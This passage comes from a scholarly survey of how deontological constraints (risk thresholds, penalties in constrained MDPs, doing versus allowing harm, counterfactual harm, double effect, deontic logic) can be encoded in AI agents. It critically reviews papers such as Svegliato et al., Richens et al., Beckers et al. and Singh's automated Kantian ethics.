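A defender of thresholds can apply t to the whole sequence of acts, much as the constrained MDP adds up expected violations over an episode. Huemer objects using the example of criminal courts. In this example, there is an absolute ban on punishing the innocent, t is 5%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is no more than 1 in 20,000, a thousandth of t. If every case is at that limit, the total risk passes 5% after 1,026 convictions, and courts must then acquit everyone. Counting only the risks each juror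 has taken herself would make the standard of proof depend on who is on the jury. A juror who has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need about 99% certainty the next time, while a new juror would need 95%.

A designer who sets τ has to answer the same question. If each of 1,000 robots is allowed 0.01 injuries a year, the fleet is allowed 10 a year. If the allowance renews each morning, it sets no fixed limit on the injuries a robot causes over its working life.

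Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend thresholds by basing the constraint on what each person is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to the risk to himself, which is 4% whether or not someone shoots the other. In a constrained MDP, this means setting a separate limit for each person. Two 4% risks to the same person would together still exceed the limit, but such cases are rarer.

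Huemer objects to limits of this kind with a case in which a soldier can end a war using any of three tactics, each of which would save many more people than it would kill. The limit on the risk to any one innocent person is 10%.

| Tactic | Highest risk to any one person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb a building of 500 people, who are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 |
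| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, with a million civilians in each | 10% | 1,000,000 |

The individual limit forbids only the shooting. This is a serious problem if the limit is a machine's only moral constraint, because the machine could satisfy it by choosing its victims at random. A designer could add a limit on total expected deaths, but that would bring back the problem with sequences.

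In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar objects that whether a risk falls below a threshold depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A firefighter who may ignore any possibility below 1% must take seriously a 3% chance that the wind turns against her. But if she splits that chance into four wind directions at 0.75% each, she may ignore them all. In *In dubious battle* (2018), he concludes that the threshold approach faces insurmountable obstacles in the ethics of killing.

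Both Lazar and Huemer prefer to give a duty a finite weight W and count a probability p of violating it as p × W, which is equivalent to the finite penalty. An absolutist would therefore still call the courier's short cut a failure, but a moderate accepts that some gain justifies a 1% risk and can object only that the penalty of 100 was too low.

Lazar thinks that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it seemed, at the time of the act, that the victim was innocent. A designer can easily include this refinement in a reward by making c rise with the probability of a violation, say from 100 at 1% to 1,000 at 90%.

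Lazar still doubts that a single scale of weights is enough. In three of his cases, you may divert a trolley from ten people towards two, and you may save your own child instead of ten strangers, but you may not save your child by diverting a trolley towards two people. Let K be the weight against killing the two, T the weight of saving the ten and S the weight of saving your child. The permissions require T ≥ K and S ≥ T, and therefore S ≥ K, but the prohibition requires K > S. Lazar concludes that a reason's power to justify an act differs from its power to require one, so he keeps the probability-weighted sums but drops the rule that the agent must maximise them.

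### Whose violations, and when

The examples of the skiers and the courts concern how many violations an agent may risk, but deontologists also care whose violations they are. As the example of Abe's promises showed, a reward can reflect this by counting only the agent's own violations, but the agent will then commit one violation now to avoid committing several later.

Suppose a hospital robot has mistakenly given three patients a slow poison and can make an antidote only by killing a fourth. If its reward is −1 for each patient it kills and its discount factor γ is 0.9, it kills the fourth patient to avoid the three deaths at the next step.

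Deontologists disagree about whether someone may kill one person when that is the only way to avoid killing five others herself. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* rejects the view that she may minimise her own violations, and treats constraints as relative to times as well as agents. *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations* (2021) defends that view. Steuwer, in *Constraints, You, and Your Victims*, explains the ban on such trade-offs by the agent's relation to each person she might wrong.

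A designer therefore has to choose among three aims, which call for different rewards:

| Aim | What the reward needs | Kills one to stop two killings by others | Kills one to avoid three killings of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few violations | −1 for each violation by anyone, with other people's acts in the state | Yes | Yes |
| Few violations by me | −1 for each of the agent's own violations, added up over time | No | Yes |
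| No violation by me now | −1 for a violation at the present step, and nothing for later ones | No | No |

For the last aim, the designer can set a separate discount factor of 0 for violations, so that at each step t the agent maximises E[Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + …] − cE[Vₜ]. Alternatively, she can add a filter that blocks forbidden actions at each step.

Some robots have an *ethical governor*, a filter that checks each action just before the robot performs it. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) criticises these governors as short-sighted. For example, a governor would let a care robot promise two residents a visit at the same hour, because making the second promise doesn't itself break the first, even though the robot will have to break one of them when the hour comes.

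### Ethically compliant planning

Svegliato and colleagues' alternative is to check whole policies. The agent maximises the value of its task over only those policies that satisfy a moral principle. They implement three such principles, each loosely based on an ethical theory, and apply them to a simulated car crossing a city:

- *Divine command theory*, on which right and wrong depend on what a divine being commands, becomes a list of forbidden states. The policy must have zero probability of entering any of them.
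- W. D. Ross's *prima facie duties*, which can conflict and outweigh one another, become penalties for neglecting each duty. The expected total must stay within a tolerance.
- *Virtue ethics* becomes a set of example journeys by a morally exemplary driver. In every situation, the car may do only what some example shows.

They measured the "price of morality", which is how much task performance a car loses by following each principle, compared with a car that follows none. A high speed is 10 miles per hour over the limit, and a normal speed is at the limit.

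| Principle | Setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | High speed | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| | The same, and normal speed among many pedestrians | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties | Tolerance of 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| | Tolerance of 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| | Tolerance of 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Exemplars | Cautious driving | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
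| | The same, and avoiding highways and busy places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

The cautious exemplars and the longer list of forbidden states reduce performance by exactly the same amount on all three trips, because both lead the car to drive at normal speed when there are few pedestrians and at low speed when there are many. The two theories have little in common, so the figures measure the effect of particular traffic rules rather than of either theory.

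With a tolerance of 9, the car used up its tolerance on the first road, where it sometimes drove faster than it otherwise would have, and then drove carefully. Discounting, however, favours late violations. Svegliato and colleagues define the expected penalty without discounting, but the constraint in their program uses discounted counts. If γ were 0.9, a violation ten steps away would use up 35% as much of the tolerance as an immediate one.

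In this simulation, a car can easily avoid the forbidden states because it chooses its speed after seeing how many pedestrians there are. If no policy satisfies the principle, Svegliato and colleagues call the system "unrealizable" and tell the developer to reconsider the model or the moral settings. The poisoning robot would be unrealizable if its principle forbade every state in which it had killed someone.

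They also asked seven planning and robotics experts to build a car that would commit a certain kind of traffic violation at most once per trip on average, and would never speed among many pedestrians. Every expert who used the duties framework produced a policy that was optimal for the trip and had exactly one expected violation. When they edited the reward instead, most of their cars either broke the rules or were slower than necessary. Editing the reward also took longer, a mean of 45 minutes rather than 24. The task favoured the framework because the requirement was a limit on expected violations, and a penalty can fit such a limit badly, as in the garden example.

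### A penalty of 100 for swerving

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) encodes a Kantian prohibition as a finite penalty. When a collision is unavoidable, its driving agent can stay on course or swerve left or right. A swerve that injures anyone gets a reward of −100, and everything else gets 0. The paper claims that, because of this penalty, the policy never chooses such a swerve "under any weighting configuration".

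The total reward is

0.3 × base reward + 0.7 × learned reward + λ × explicit moral reward,

where the learned reward comes from people's preferences and λ is 0 or 1. The penalty belongs to the explicit term, and the default λ is 0, which multiplies it by nothing. Mbrice and colleagues report no run with the term switched on, so their experiments don't support the claim.

With λ at 1, the claim is plausible for their scenarios. They clip the learned reward to between −3 and 3, so it can favour a swerve by at most 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. The base reward would have to favour the swerve by more than about 319 to offset the rest of the penalty. This depends on the agent knowing how many pedestrians each action will hit, as it does in these scenarios. If a swerve had only a 1% chance of injuring someone, the expected penalty would be −1, and the learned reward alone could outweigh it.

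The Kantian results do not test the penalty either. The correct answer in all 200 scenarios was to stay on course, so an agent could score perfectly while ignoring the scene. Mbrice and colleagues therefore treat this condition as a check that their training works. The rule that generated the answers also differs from the penalty. If one side of the road were empty, the penalty would allow the car to swerve into it, but the rule would still require the car to stay on course.

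The utilitarian version, which was meant to minimise casualties, matched the correct answer in 42.5% of test cases when it learned from human preferences and in up to 90.3% when it learned from a direct reward. Mbrice and colleagues attribute the gap to the raters' preference for inaction and self-sacrifice over redirecting harm. This explanation is doubtful. There were only two raters, and a dislike of redirecting harm should discourage swerving in either direction. The agent did swerve right, but it never swerved left, which was the correct answer in half of the scenarios.

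### Ranking states instead of acts

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) encodes duty as a preference between states. Before taking its next action, the paper's "deontic" agent checks whether another available action would produce a morally preferable state. If so, it switches to that action.

They tested it on 1,000 simulated rescue missions. A vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid had to collect an assigned victim before a deadline, without entering hazard zones. An "amoral" agent ignored the zones. A utilitarian agent also made detours to pick up other victims. It scored 100 points for each rescue, minus its hazard exposure. A "utilitarian-deontic" agent made such detours but obeyed the rule against entering hazard zones. A "dutiful" agent did the same, but refused any detour that would make it miss the assigned victim.

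| Agent | Missions completed when hazards cost no extra time | Entered hazard zones |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 100% | Yes |
| Utilitarian | 63.3% | Yes |
| Deontic | 81.1% | No |
| Utilitarian-deontic | 50.7% | No |
| Dutiful | 81.1% | No |

Obeying the rule therefore lowered the deontic agent's result by about 19 percentage points compared with the amoral one. When hazards also slowed the vehicle, the deontic agent did better than the amoral one (81.3% against 72.6%), because avoiding hazards was then good planning as well. The dutiful agent also rescued more victims on average than the utilitarian-deontic one (1.54 against 1.36, when hazards did not slow the vehicle), so keeping its commitment did not reduce the number rescued.

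Ranking states works for this rule because only the agent's own move can put it in a hazard zone. For a duty not to kill, the states must also record who did each killing. If they record only how many people have been killed, the agent prefers one killing to two and will kill one person to prevent others from killing two. Since the agent compares only the states one step ahead, it would not kill now to avoid killing three people later. For the same reason, it could take a harmless step without detecting that it leads to a place where it can only do wrong.

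### The trolley under a flat ban

In the double trolley problem, a flat ban on killing scores an option −1 if the agent kills anyone and 0 otherwise:

| Option | Deaths | Score under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 1 | −1 |
| Switch | 2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 5 | 0 |

On these scores alone, the agent does nothing. If each life saved also counts for 1, its choice depends on how the ban is encoded. A finite penalty keeps the agent from pushing only if the penalty exceeds 4, or 999 with a thousand people on the main track. With a limit of 0.5 expected violations, the agent pushes half the time. Only removing the forbidden actions or giving the ban lexical priority makes it do nothing however many people are on the main track.

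The ban also treats pushing and switching as equally bad, although many deontologists consider switching less serious. If doing nothing were not an option, the two would tie under a lexical ban, and the agent would choose the one with fewer deaths, which is pushing. To make it switch instead, the designer needs a score that distinguishes ways of killing.

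## Doing, allowing and intending harm

A flat ban on killing relies on a distinction between *doing* harm and *allowing* it. Someone who holds a child's head under water kills the child, while someone who watches a child drown lets the child die. To rank switching above pushing in the double trolley problem, a designer needs another distinction, between harm that an agent *intends* and harm that it merely foresees. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, an act with a good and a bad effect can be permissible if the agent intends only the good effect, does not use the bad effect as a means to it, and achieves enough good to outweigh the harm.

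### The cases behind the distinctions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two cases from Philippa Foot. A judge can prevent a riot that will kill five innocent people by framing and killing an innocent man. A trolley driver can steer away from five people onto a track where the trolley will kill one. Foot thought that the driver may turn but the judge may not kill. The doctrine of double effect would explain this difference, since the judge uses the man's death to calm the rioters and the driver only foresees a death. Foot preferred a different explanation, that the judge must choose between killing one and letting five die, while the driver must choose between killing one and killing five.

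Judith Jarvis Thomson then replaced the driver with a bystander, who lets the five die if he does nothing. Most people still think he may turn the trolley, so the difference between doing and allowing cannot explain every verdict. (Thomson later decided that he may not turn it.) Frances Kamm argues that the difference still matters here, because the bystander would have to leave the trolley alone if there were five people on each track.

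Foot bases the distinction between doing and allowing harm on rights. She holds that rights against interference (negative rights) are generally stronger than rights to receive help (positive rights). Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, also defends the distinction by appeal to rights. He argues that if other people were permitted to injure me whenever they would gain more than I lost, my body would in effect belong to the community.

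James Rachels objects by comparing two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Few people think Smith behaves worse, and Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

Shelly Kagan replies that this inference assumes each morally relevant factor adds a fixed amount to an act's status, regardless of the act's other features. Perhaps doing harm usually matters, but not when the motive is this bad. A designer who gives her machine a separate, constant penalty for doing harm makes the same assumption as Rachels.

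Quinn replies that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad an unjustified act is. The police entering your home is easier to justify than a neighbour entering it, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a neighbour. Smith and Jones both have no justification, so their acts can be equally bad. On this view, a designer needs two numbers for each kind of harm, one for the benefit that would justify it and one for how wrong it is without that benefit.

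### Why waiting is just another action

An MDP does not represent the distinction between doing and allowing harm. The trolley agent's actions are push, switch and wait, and waiting leads to a state with five deaths just as switching leads to a state with two. The designer can give waiting a reward of 0 by hand, but then she decides for each case what counts as doing harm.

She also cannot simply equate waiting with allowing, because a person can do harm by not acting. An actor who fails to turn up, for example, spoils the performance. Jonathan Bennett imagines someone who finds himself sitting on another person's chest and suffocates that person by keeping still.

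Bennett's test is easy to program. Roughly, an agent does harm if most of the ways it could have behaved would have avoided the harm, and allows it otherwise. But the result depends on how the designer divides up the actions. If a robot can fire a gun or take any of nine harmless actions, firing counts as doing harm. If the designer instead counts ten slightly different aims as separate actions, all of them fatal, then ten of the nineteen actions lead to the death, and the same shot counts as allowing it.

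### Three repairs

Most designers would instead name a default action ā, such as waiting. Let L(a) be what the victim loses when the agent does a. The designer can then measure the harm that the agent does in one of three ways:

- *Marked default*: count L(a) if the agent departs from the default, and 0 if it does not.
- *Comparison*: count max(0, L(a) − L(ā)), where L(ā) is what the victim would have lost in the same circumstances under the default.
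- *Causal path*: make the same comparison, but hold certain other events fixed, so that an act is not excused by a threat that it happened to forestall.

With waiting as the default, they give these verdicts:

| Case | Marked default | Comparison | Causal path | Usual judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jogging past a drowning swimmer | Does harm | Does not | Does not | Allows harm |
| Cancelling a payment that feeds a starving child | Does harm | Does harm | Does harm | Disputed |
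| Turning a trolley onto one person | Does harm | Does harm | Does harm | Does harm |
| Torturing a prisoner whom a colleague would otherwise have tortured | Does harm | Does not | Does harm | Does harm |
| Suffocating someone by staying seated on her chest | Does not | Does not | Does not | Does harm |

Marking one action as the default fails when an agent withholds aid while doing something irrelevant. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened under the default fixes this, but the torturer then does not count as doing harm, because the prisoner would have suffered anyway. Tracing the causal path from action to harm fixes that too, if the designer holds fixed that the colleague did not act. Under all three tests, a person who sits still does not count as doing harm unless the designer changes the default.

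Kagan argues that changing the point of comparison does not, in general, distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Suppose a king refuses food to his younger brother, who starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well. Comparing the outcome with a world without the agent therefore counts the king as doing harm, although he only lets his brother die. If we instead compare it with what would have happened had the agent reacted differently, every refusal to save someone counts as doing harm.

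The payment in the table is a barrier between the child and starvation. Foot counts removing a barrier as allowing harm, even when removing it takes an action. Fiona Woollard thinks removing it can count as doing harm if the barrier belongs to the victim. Woollard (2019) also discusses a proposal by Barry and Øverland to treat enabling harm as a third category. A machine that follows Woollard's view needs data on who owns what, and none of the formulas includes ownership.

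Under all three repairs, an agent who redirects a threat harms the person on the side track. None of the repairs settles whether saving the others justifies this harm.

### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the comparison into a formula. If action a in context x leads to outcome y, its harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)).

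The sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default action might have produced, U is the affected person's utility, and P is the probability of y\* under the default given what actually happened. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the action's expected utility minus the default's, so an ordinary maximiser accepts any harm that brings an equal benefit. A harm-averse agent maximises U − λh, with λ > 0.

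In their example, half the patients with a disease survive untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. Survival counts as 1 and death as 0, and the default is no treatment.

| | Survival rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm | U − λh at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
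| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.7 |

Unlike a reward for survival, the harm measure can distinguish between the treatments, because one patient in ten dies from treatment 2 and would have lived without it.

Penalising deaths after treatment 2 more heavily could give the same result here, but the penalty would favour the harmful treatment in a population where treatment 1 causes the allergic reactions. Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this for any objective that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome. If outcomes matter enough to the person, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make an agent with that objective choose needlessly harmful actions, even if it retrains afterwards. The theorem does not show that such a change is likely.

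Penalising variance is also no substitute for harm aversion. In the paper's example, an assistant manages an investment for Alice and can scale it up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An agent that penalises variance never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty. If the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment, because it treats market fluctuations as if it had caused them. A sufficiently harm-averse agent makes the trade, because doing so cannot leave Alice worse off than leaving her investment alone.

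Their experiment used a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, which other researchers had fitted to randomised trials. The model predicts how much a daily dose reduces symptoms. The default dose was zero. Expected improvement was greatest at 19.3 mg. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the improvement by only 2%.

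These figures are calculated from a model, not measured in patients. "Harm" here means worse symptoms than with no drug, so side effects do not count unless they show up in the symptom score. The figures also depend on how the model links one patient's responses to different doses, which trials cannot observe directly.

The two treatments show how large that gap in the data can be. A trial that found 50% survival without a treatment and 80% with it would be compatible with any expected harm from 0 to 0.2, because nobody can be in both groups. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) shows that, for software that helps experts make predictions, data can determine or at least bound the average harm under certain assumptions, so a designer can try to keep it below a chosen limit.

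### Harm as causing a bad outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility d instead of a default action. Suppose an event X = x leads to outcome o. It harms someone if there is an alternative x′ and an outcome o′ such that:

1. u(o) < d; and
2. X = x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

The harm is *strict* if, in addition, u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would really have followed from x′.

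Under their test, X = x was a cause of outcome o if setting X to x′, while holding some other variables at their actual values, changes the outcome to o′. A further condition removes irrelevant parts of a cause. The test counts the torturer's action as a cause of the harm because, with the colleague's inaction held fixed, the prisoner would have been unharmed if the torturer had refrained.

Their main example is a self-driving car that suddenly meets a stationary car. It steers into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob. His utility is 0.5 with this injury, 0 if he hits the stationary car and 1 if he is unhurt, and d is also 1. If we hold fixed the fact that Bob did not hit the stationary car, he would have been unhurt had his car not steered into the fence, so steering harmed him. But without steering, his car would actually have hit the stationary car, which would have been worse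 for him, so the harm was not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified.

Bob answers that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved around the obstacle. If the model includes alerting him as an option, and he is right about his driving, the harm becomes strict.

The options included in the model also affect how much harm a treatment counts as causing. Suppose the options are treatment 1, treatment 2 and no treatment, and d is the utility of survival. Each treatment then harms the 16% of patients who die after it but would have survived the other treatment. If treatment 2 were not an option, treatment 1 would harm nobody. Richens and colleagues object that doctors usually judge a medicine against no treatment, not against the best treatment for each patient.

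They also object that the causal test can classify conduct as harmful when it is not. A soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper shoots the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier. Under the test, the officer therefore harmed him, even though the soldier would have died either way.

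Beckers and colleagues also object to measuring harm against a default action. A doctor who follows the guidelines and sets off a rare, severe allergic reaction has harmed her patient, but if following the guidelines is the default, the harm counts as zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that the right default here is no treatment. Beckers and colleagues further object that a designer who can choose which causal paths to count can tailor the verdict.

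Computing time may be a bigger problem for a machine than these counterexamples. The causal test searches through alternative actions and sets of variables, which is intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect models of harm to be small enough that this won't matter, but Richens and colleagues point out that the test cannot be run on their drug model, where doses vary continuously.

### The default carries the duty

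Suppose a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 does nothing, and her patient dies. In a second case, a passer-by with no duty to the patient does nothing, and the patient dies. The causal facts are the same, but Richens and colleagues measure harm against a different default action in each case. For the doctor, the default is treatment 1, which would have saved 60% of the patients who die untreated, so her expected harm is 0.6. For the passer-by, the default is no treatment, so his harm is 0.

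The default utility works in the same way. Beckers and colleagues suggest that a customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who relies on tips, but not a European one, who expects none. They regard this flexibility as a strength because it shows exactly what people disagree about. It also means that a designer cannot use either formula to work out what her machine owes to anyone. Before she can compute how much harm a care robot does by ignoring a fallen resident, she has to decide whether the robot is like the doctor or like the passer-by.

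### Computing intention

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed in 2018 to derive an agent's intentions from its preferences. Suppose an agent chooses act a because it has the highest expected utility. In the simplest case, the agent intends an outcome O if

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed as it would be under a)

for some alternative a′. In other words, if O were going to happen anyway, the agent would have no reason to prefer a.

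An agent that minimises deaths would push one person into the trolley's path, because pushing leads to one death and doing nothing leads to five. If the trolley were going to hit that person anyway, it would stop without a push, and doing nothing would also lead to one death. The agent would then have no reason to push, so it intends the collision. If the agent cannot push, it switches the trolley to another track, which leads to two deaths. If those two people were going to die anyway, doing nothing would lead to seven deaths and the agent would still switch, so it does not intend their deaths.

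Whether the agent intends the death depends on which variables the model uses. If the model represents the pushed person's death separately from the collision, fixing the death alone does not stop the trolley. Doing nothing would then lead to six deaths, so the agent counts as intending the collision but not the death. Few people would accept that as a defence, so the designer has to specify that intending the collision counts as intending harm.

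Felix Lindner and co-authors apply a related test to plans by removing a harmful effect and checking whether the plan still reaches its goal. Without the collision, pushing no longer saves the five, so the collision is a means. Switching saves them even if nobody is on the side track. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) list this work as one of three applications of double effect in the papers they reviewed, compared with seven of utilitarianism.

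Naveen Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord automated the doctrine in a logic with operators for what agents know, believe, desire and intend. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, give these conditions for a permissible act:

1. The act is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its net good exceeds a threshold γ.
3. The agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones.
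4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not have to act.

They leave the last condition for future work because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other situations. In one of their two simulations, a program that guards guns proves in under a second that it must lock an attacker's weapon. In the other, it takes three seconds to prove that it must not block a shot that kills an attacker and saves four police officers.

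The program reasons about intentions, but something else has to identify them. In the second simulation, whether the harm is a means or a side effect also depends on how the bad effect is described. If it is the attacker's death, one can argue that stopping him saves the officers and that his death is a side effect, but if it is the bullet hitting him, the harm is plainly a means.

A trained policy contains no formula that specifies its intentions, so a designer has to infer them. She can apply Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test to the reward function, but the result describes an agent that maximises the reward perfectly, which few trained agents do. She can also test the agent's behaviour. If it pushes people who are heavy enough to stop the trolley, she can check whether it also pushes someone visibly too light. If it doesn't, its earlier choice depended on the collision stopping the trolley,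 which is a reasonable sense of "intends". If it does, it may be repeating an act that earned reward in training. This test is informative only if the agent has learned that a person's weight affects whether the trolley stops, which it can't learn if it was trained only with heavy people.

### Two scores for the trolley

In the trolley problem, the designer can avoid asking about the agent's mental states. She can score the deaths the agent causes, or give extra weight to using a person as a means, which Lindner's deletion test identifies.

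| Option | Caused deaths | Means-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Push | −1 | −4 |
| Switch | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The means-weighted score subtracts 0.5 for each person the agent kills as a side effect and 4 for each person it uses as a means. This eight-to-one ratio does not come from the doctrine of double effect, and any ratio above two would rank switching above pushing.

Both scores assign 0 to doing nothing, which gives no weight to the five deaths the agent allows. But Foot and Quinn claim only that the right not to be harmed is stronger than the right to help. If each allowed death counts for w, doing nothing scores −5w and is the best option on either score only if w is below 0.2. At w = 0.3, doing nothing scores −1.5, and the agent pushes if it counts caused deaths and switches if it gives extra weight to means.

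## Duties as formulas in deontic logic

The designer chose the weights in the trolley scores, since no deontological theory specifies them. If she writes duties as formulas instead, she needs no weights, because a formula only classifies an act as obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

In *standard deontic logic*, Op means that p ought to be the case. Prohibition and permission are defined using O. p is forbidden if O¬p (it ought not to be the case), and permitted if ¬O¬p. Logicians usually explain O with possible worlds. Each world has some ideal counterparts, in which everything is as it ought to be, and Op is true in a world if p holds in all of its ideal counterparts.

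Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, list two axioms:

- *K*: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that q holds whenever p does, and p ought to hold, then q ought to hold.
- *D*: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

Under D, the characteristic axiom of the logic, p and not-p cannot both be obligatory. The axiom holds because every world has at least one ideal counterpart, where p cannot be both true and false. Like Brown's condition on consequentialist theories, it excludes moral dilemmas. If a care robot has promised to visit two residents at the same hour, a designer who writes both promises as obligations gets a contradiction.

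### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that this logic mishandles duties that arise when someone breaks another duty. Let g mean that Jones goes to help his neighbours, and t that he tells them he is coming.

1. Jones ought to go: Og.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them: O(g → t).
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them: ¬g → O¬t.
4. He does not go: ¬g.

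In English these sentences are consistent, and none follows from the others. But by axiom K, the second implies Og → Ot, which together with Og gives Ot. The third and fourth give O¬t, and by axiom D, Ot and O¬t cannot both be true.

Rewriting the conditionals does not help, since either rewritten sentence would be redundant, which the English original is not. If the third sentence becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from the first, because Jones goes in every ideal world and a conditional with a false "if" clause counts as true. If the second becomes g → Ot, it follows from the fourth, because Jones does not in fact go and the "if" clause is again false.

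A machine that reasons this way is dangerous because it can derive any statement from a contradiction. Benzmüller and colleagues found Chisholm's pattern in European data protection law, which requires companies to process personal data lawfully and to erase data they have processed unlawfully. They added a duty under a customer's contract to keep lawfully processed data, and supposed that a company had processed Peter's data unlawfully. A theorem prover derived a contradiction within milliseconds, and also derived a duty to kill Mary, the other person in the example.

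*Dyadic* deontic logic avoids this by attaching each obligation to a context. O(q/p) means that q ought to be the case given p. In a version called system E, it is true if q holds in all of the best worlds where p holds. Suppose we rank Jones's options like this:

| Rank | Goes | Tells them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | Yes |

In system E, a dyadic deontic logic, a duty is what holds in the best worlds where its condition is met. In Chisholm's example, a man ought to go to help his neighbours, because he goes in the best world. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, because he tells them in the best world where he goes. If he stays at home, he ought not to tell them, because he doesn't in the best world where he stays at home. These duties are all consistent with his staying at home. When Benzmüller and colleagues moved the data protection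 rules into system E, the contradiction disappeared, and so did the duty to kill Mary that had followed from it.

However, system E does not derive that Jones, who is staying at home, simply ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. The designer still has to say which context the agent should act on. Another dyadic logic, by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, has separate operators for what an agent ought to do given the alternatives actually open to her and what she ought to do given those potentially open (Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, 2018, *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*). If the last bus has left, Jones's actual obligation is not to tell them he is coming, but he is still violating his primary obligation to go.

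### Adding the categorical imperative

Kant's Formula of Universal Law, one version of his *categorical imperative*, requires us to act only on maxims that we could at the same time will as universal laws. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) adds this principle to Carmo and Jones's logic as an axiom, using Isabelle, a program for building and checking proofs.

Singh writes a maxim as a circumstance C, an act A and a goal G, as in "When I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money." An agent wills the maxim if she does A whenever C holds. The maxim is effective if she achieves G exactly when she wills it. The axiom prohibits any maxim that would not be effective if everyone willed it.

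This follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading of Kant. On a rival reading, a maxim fails only if it would be impossible for everyone to act on it. That rules out false promises, since nobody could make them if promising died out, but not murder, which remains possible however many people commit it.

Singh checked the axiom with Nitpick, a program that searches for small models and counterexamples. Nitpick found a case where the base logic holds and the axiom fails, so the axiom does not follow from the base logic. It also found a case where both hold, so they are consistent. Singh then ran eight tests to check, for example, whether obligations apply to everyone alike, whether they ever conflict, and whether the system can prohibit both conventional acts, such as false promising, and natural ones, such as killing. Singh's version passed all eight, Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation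 passed two, and the base logic passed none.

Singh used the tests to guide development, so a perfect score shows only that the program meets its specification, which came partly from moral intuition. Also, none of the eight tests requires the system to permit anything.

This gap matters because the definitions as printed prohibit far too much. Singh applies the axiom only to well-formed maxims, to exclude empty ones such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast." A maxim is well-formed for an agent only if C → A is false in every world. But the agent wills it only if C → A is true in every world, so nobody can will a well-formed maxim. The condition "if everyone wills it, it is not effective" is therefore trivially true, and the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim, including harmless ones.

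Singh proves that joking is permissible and lying is not, because a lie achieves its goal only if someone believes it, while a joke does not need to be believed. Under the printed definitions, though, a well-formed maxim can be proved permissible only from assumptions that contradict one another. Singh presumably intended a weaker condition, that the circumstances do not already include the act. Nitpick's consistency check could not reveal the problem, because a theory that prohibits everything can be consistent.

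### A false promise, line by line

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, also adopts Korsgaard's reading but leaves out the circumstances. The paper's Formula of the Universal Law Logic represents a maxim as an act done for a purpose. If Karli plans to make Jan a false promise of repayment in order to have money to travel, her maxim is

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli)).

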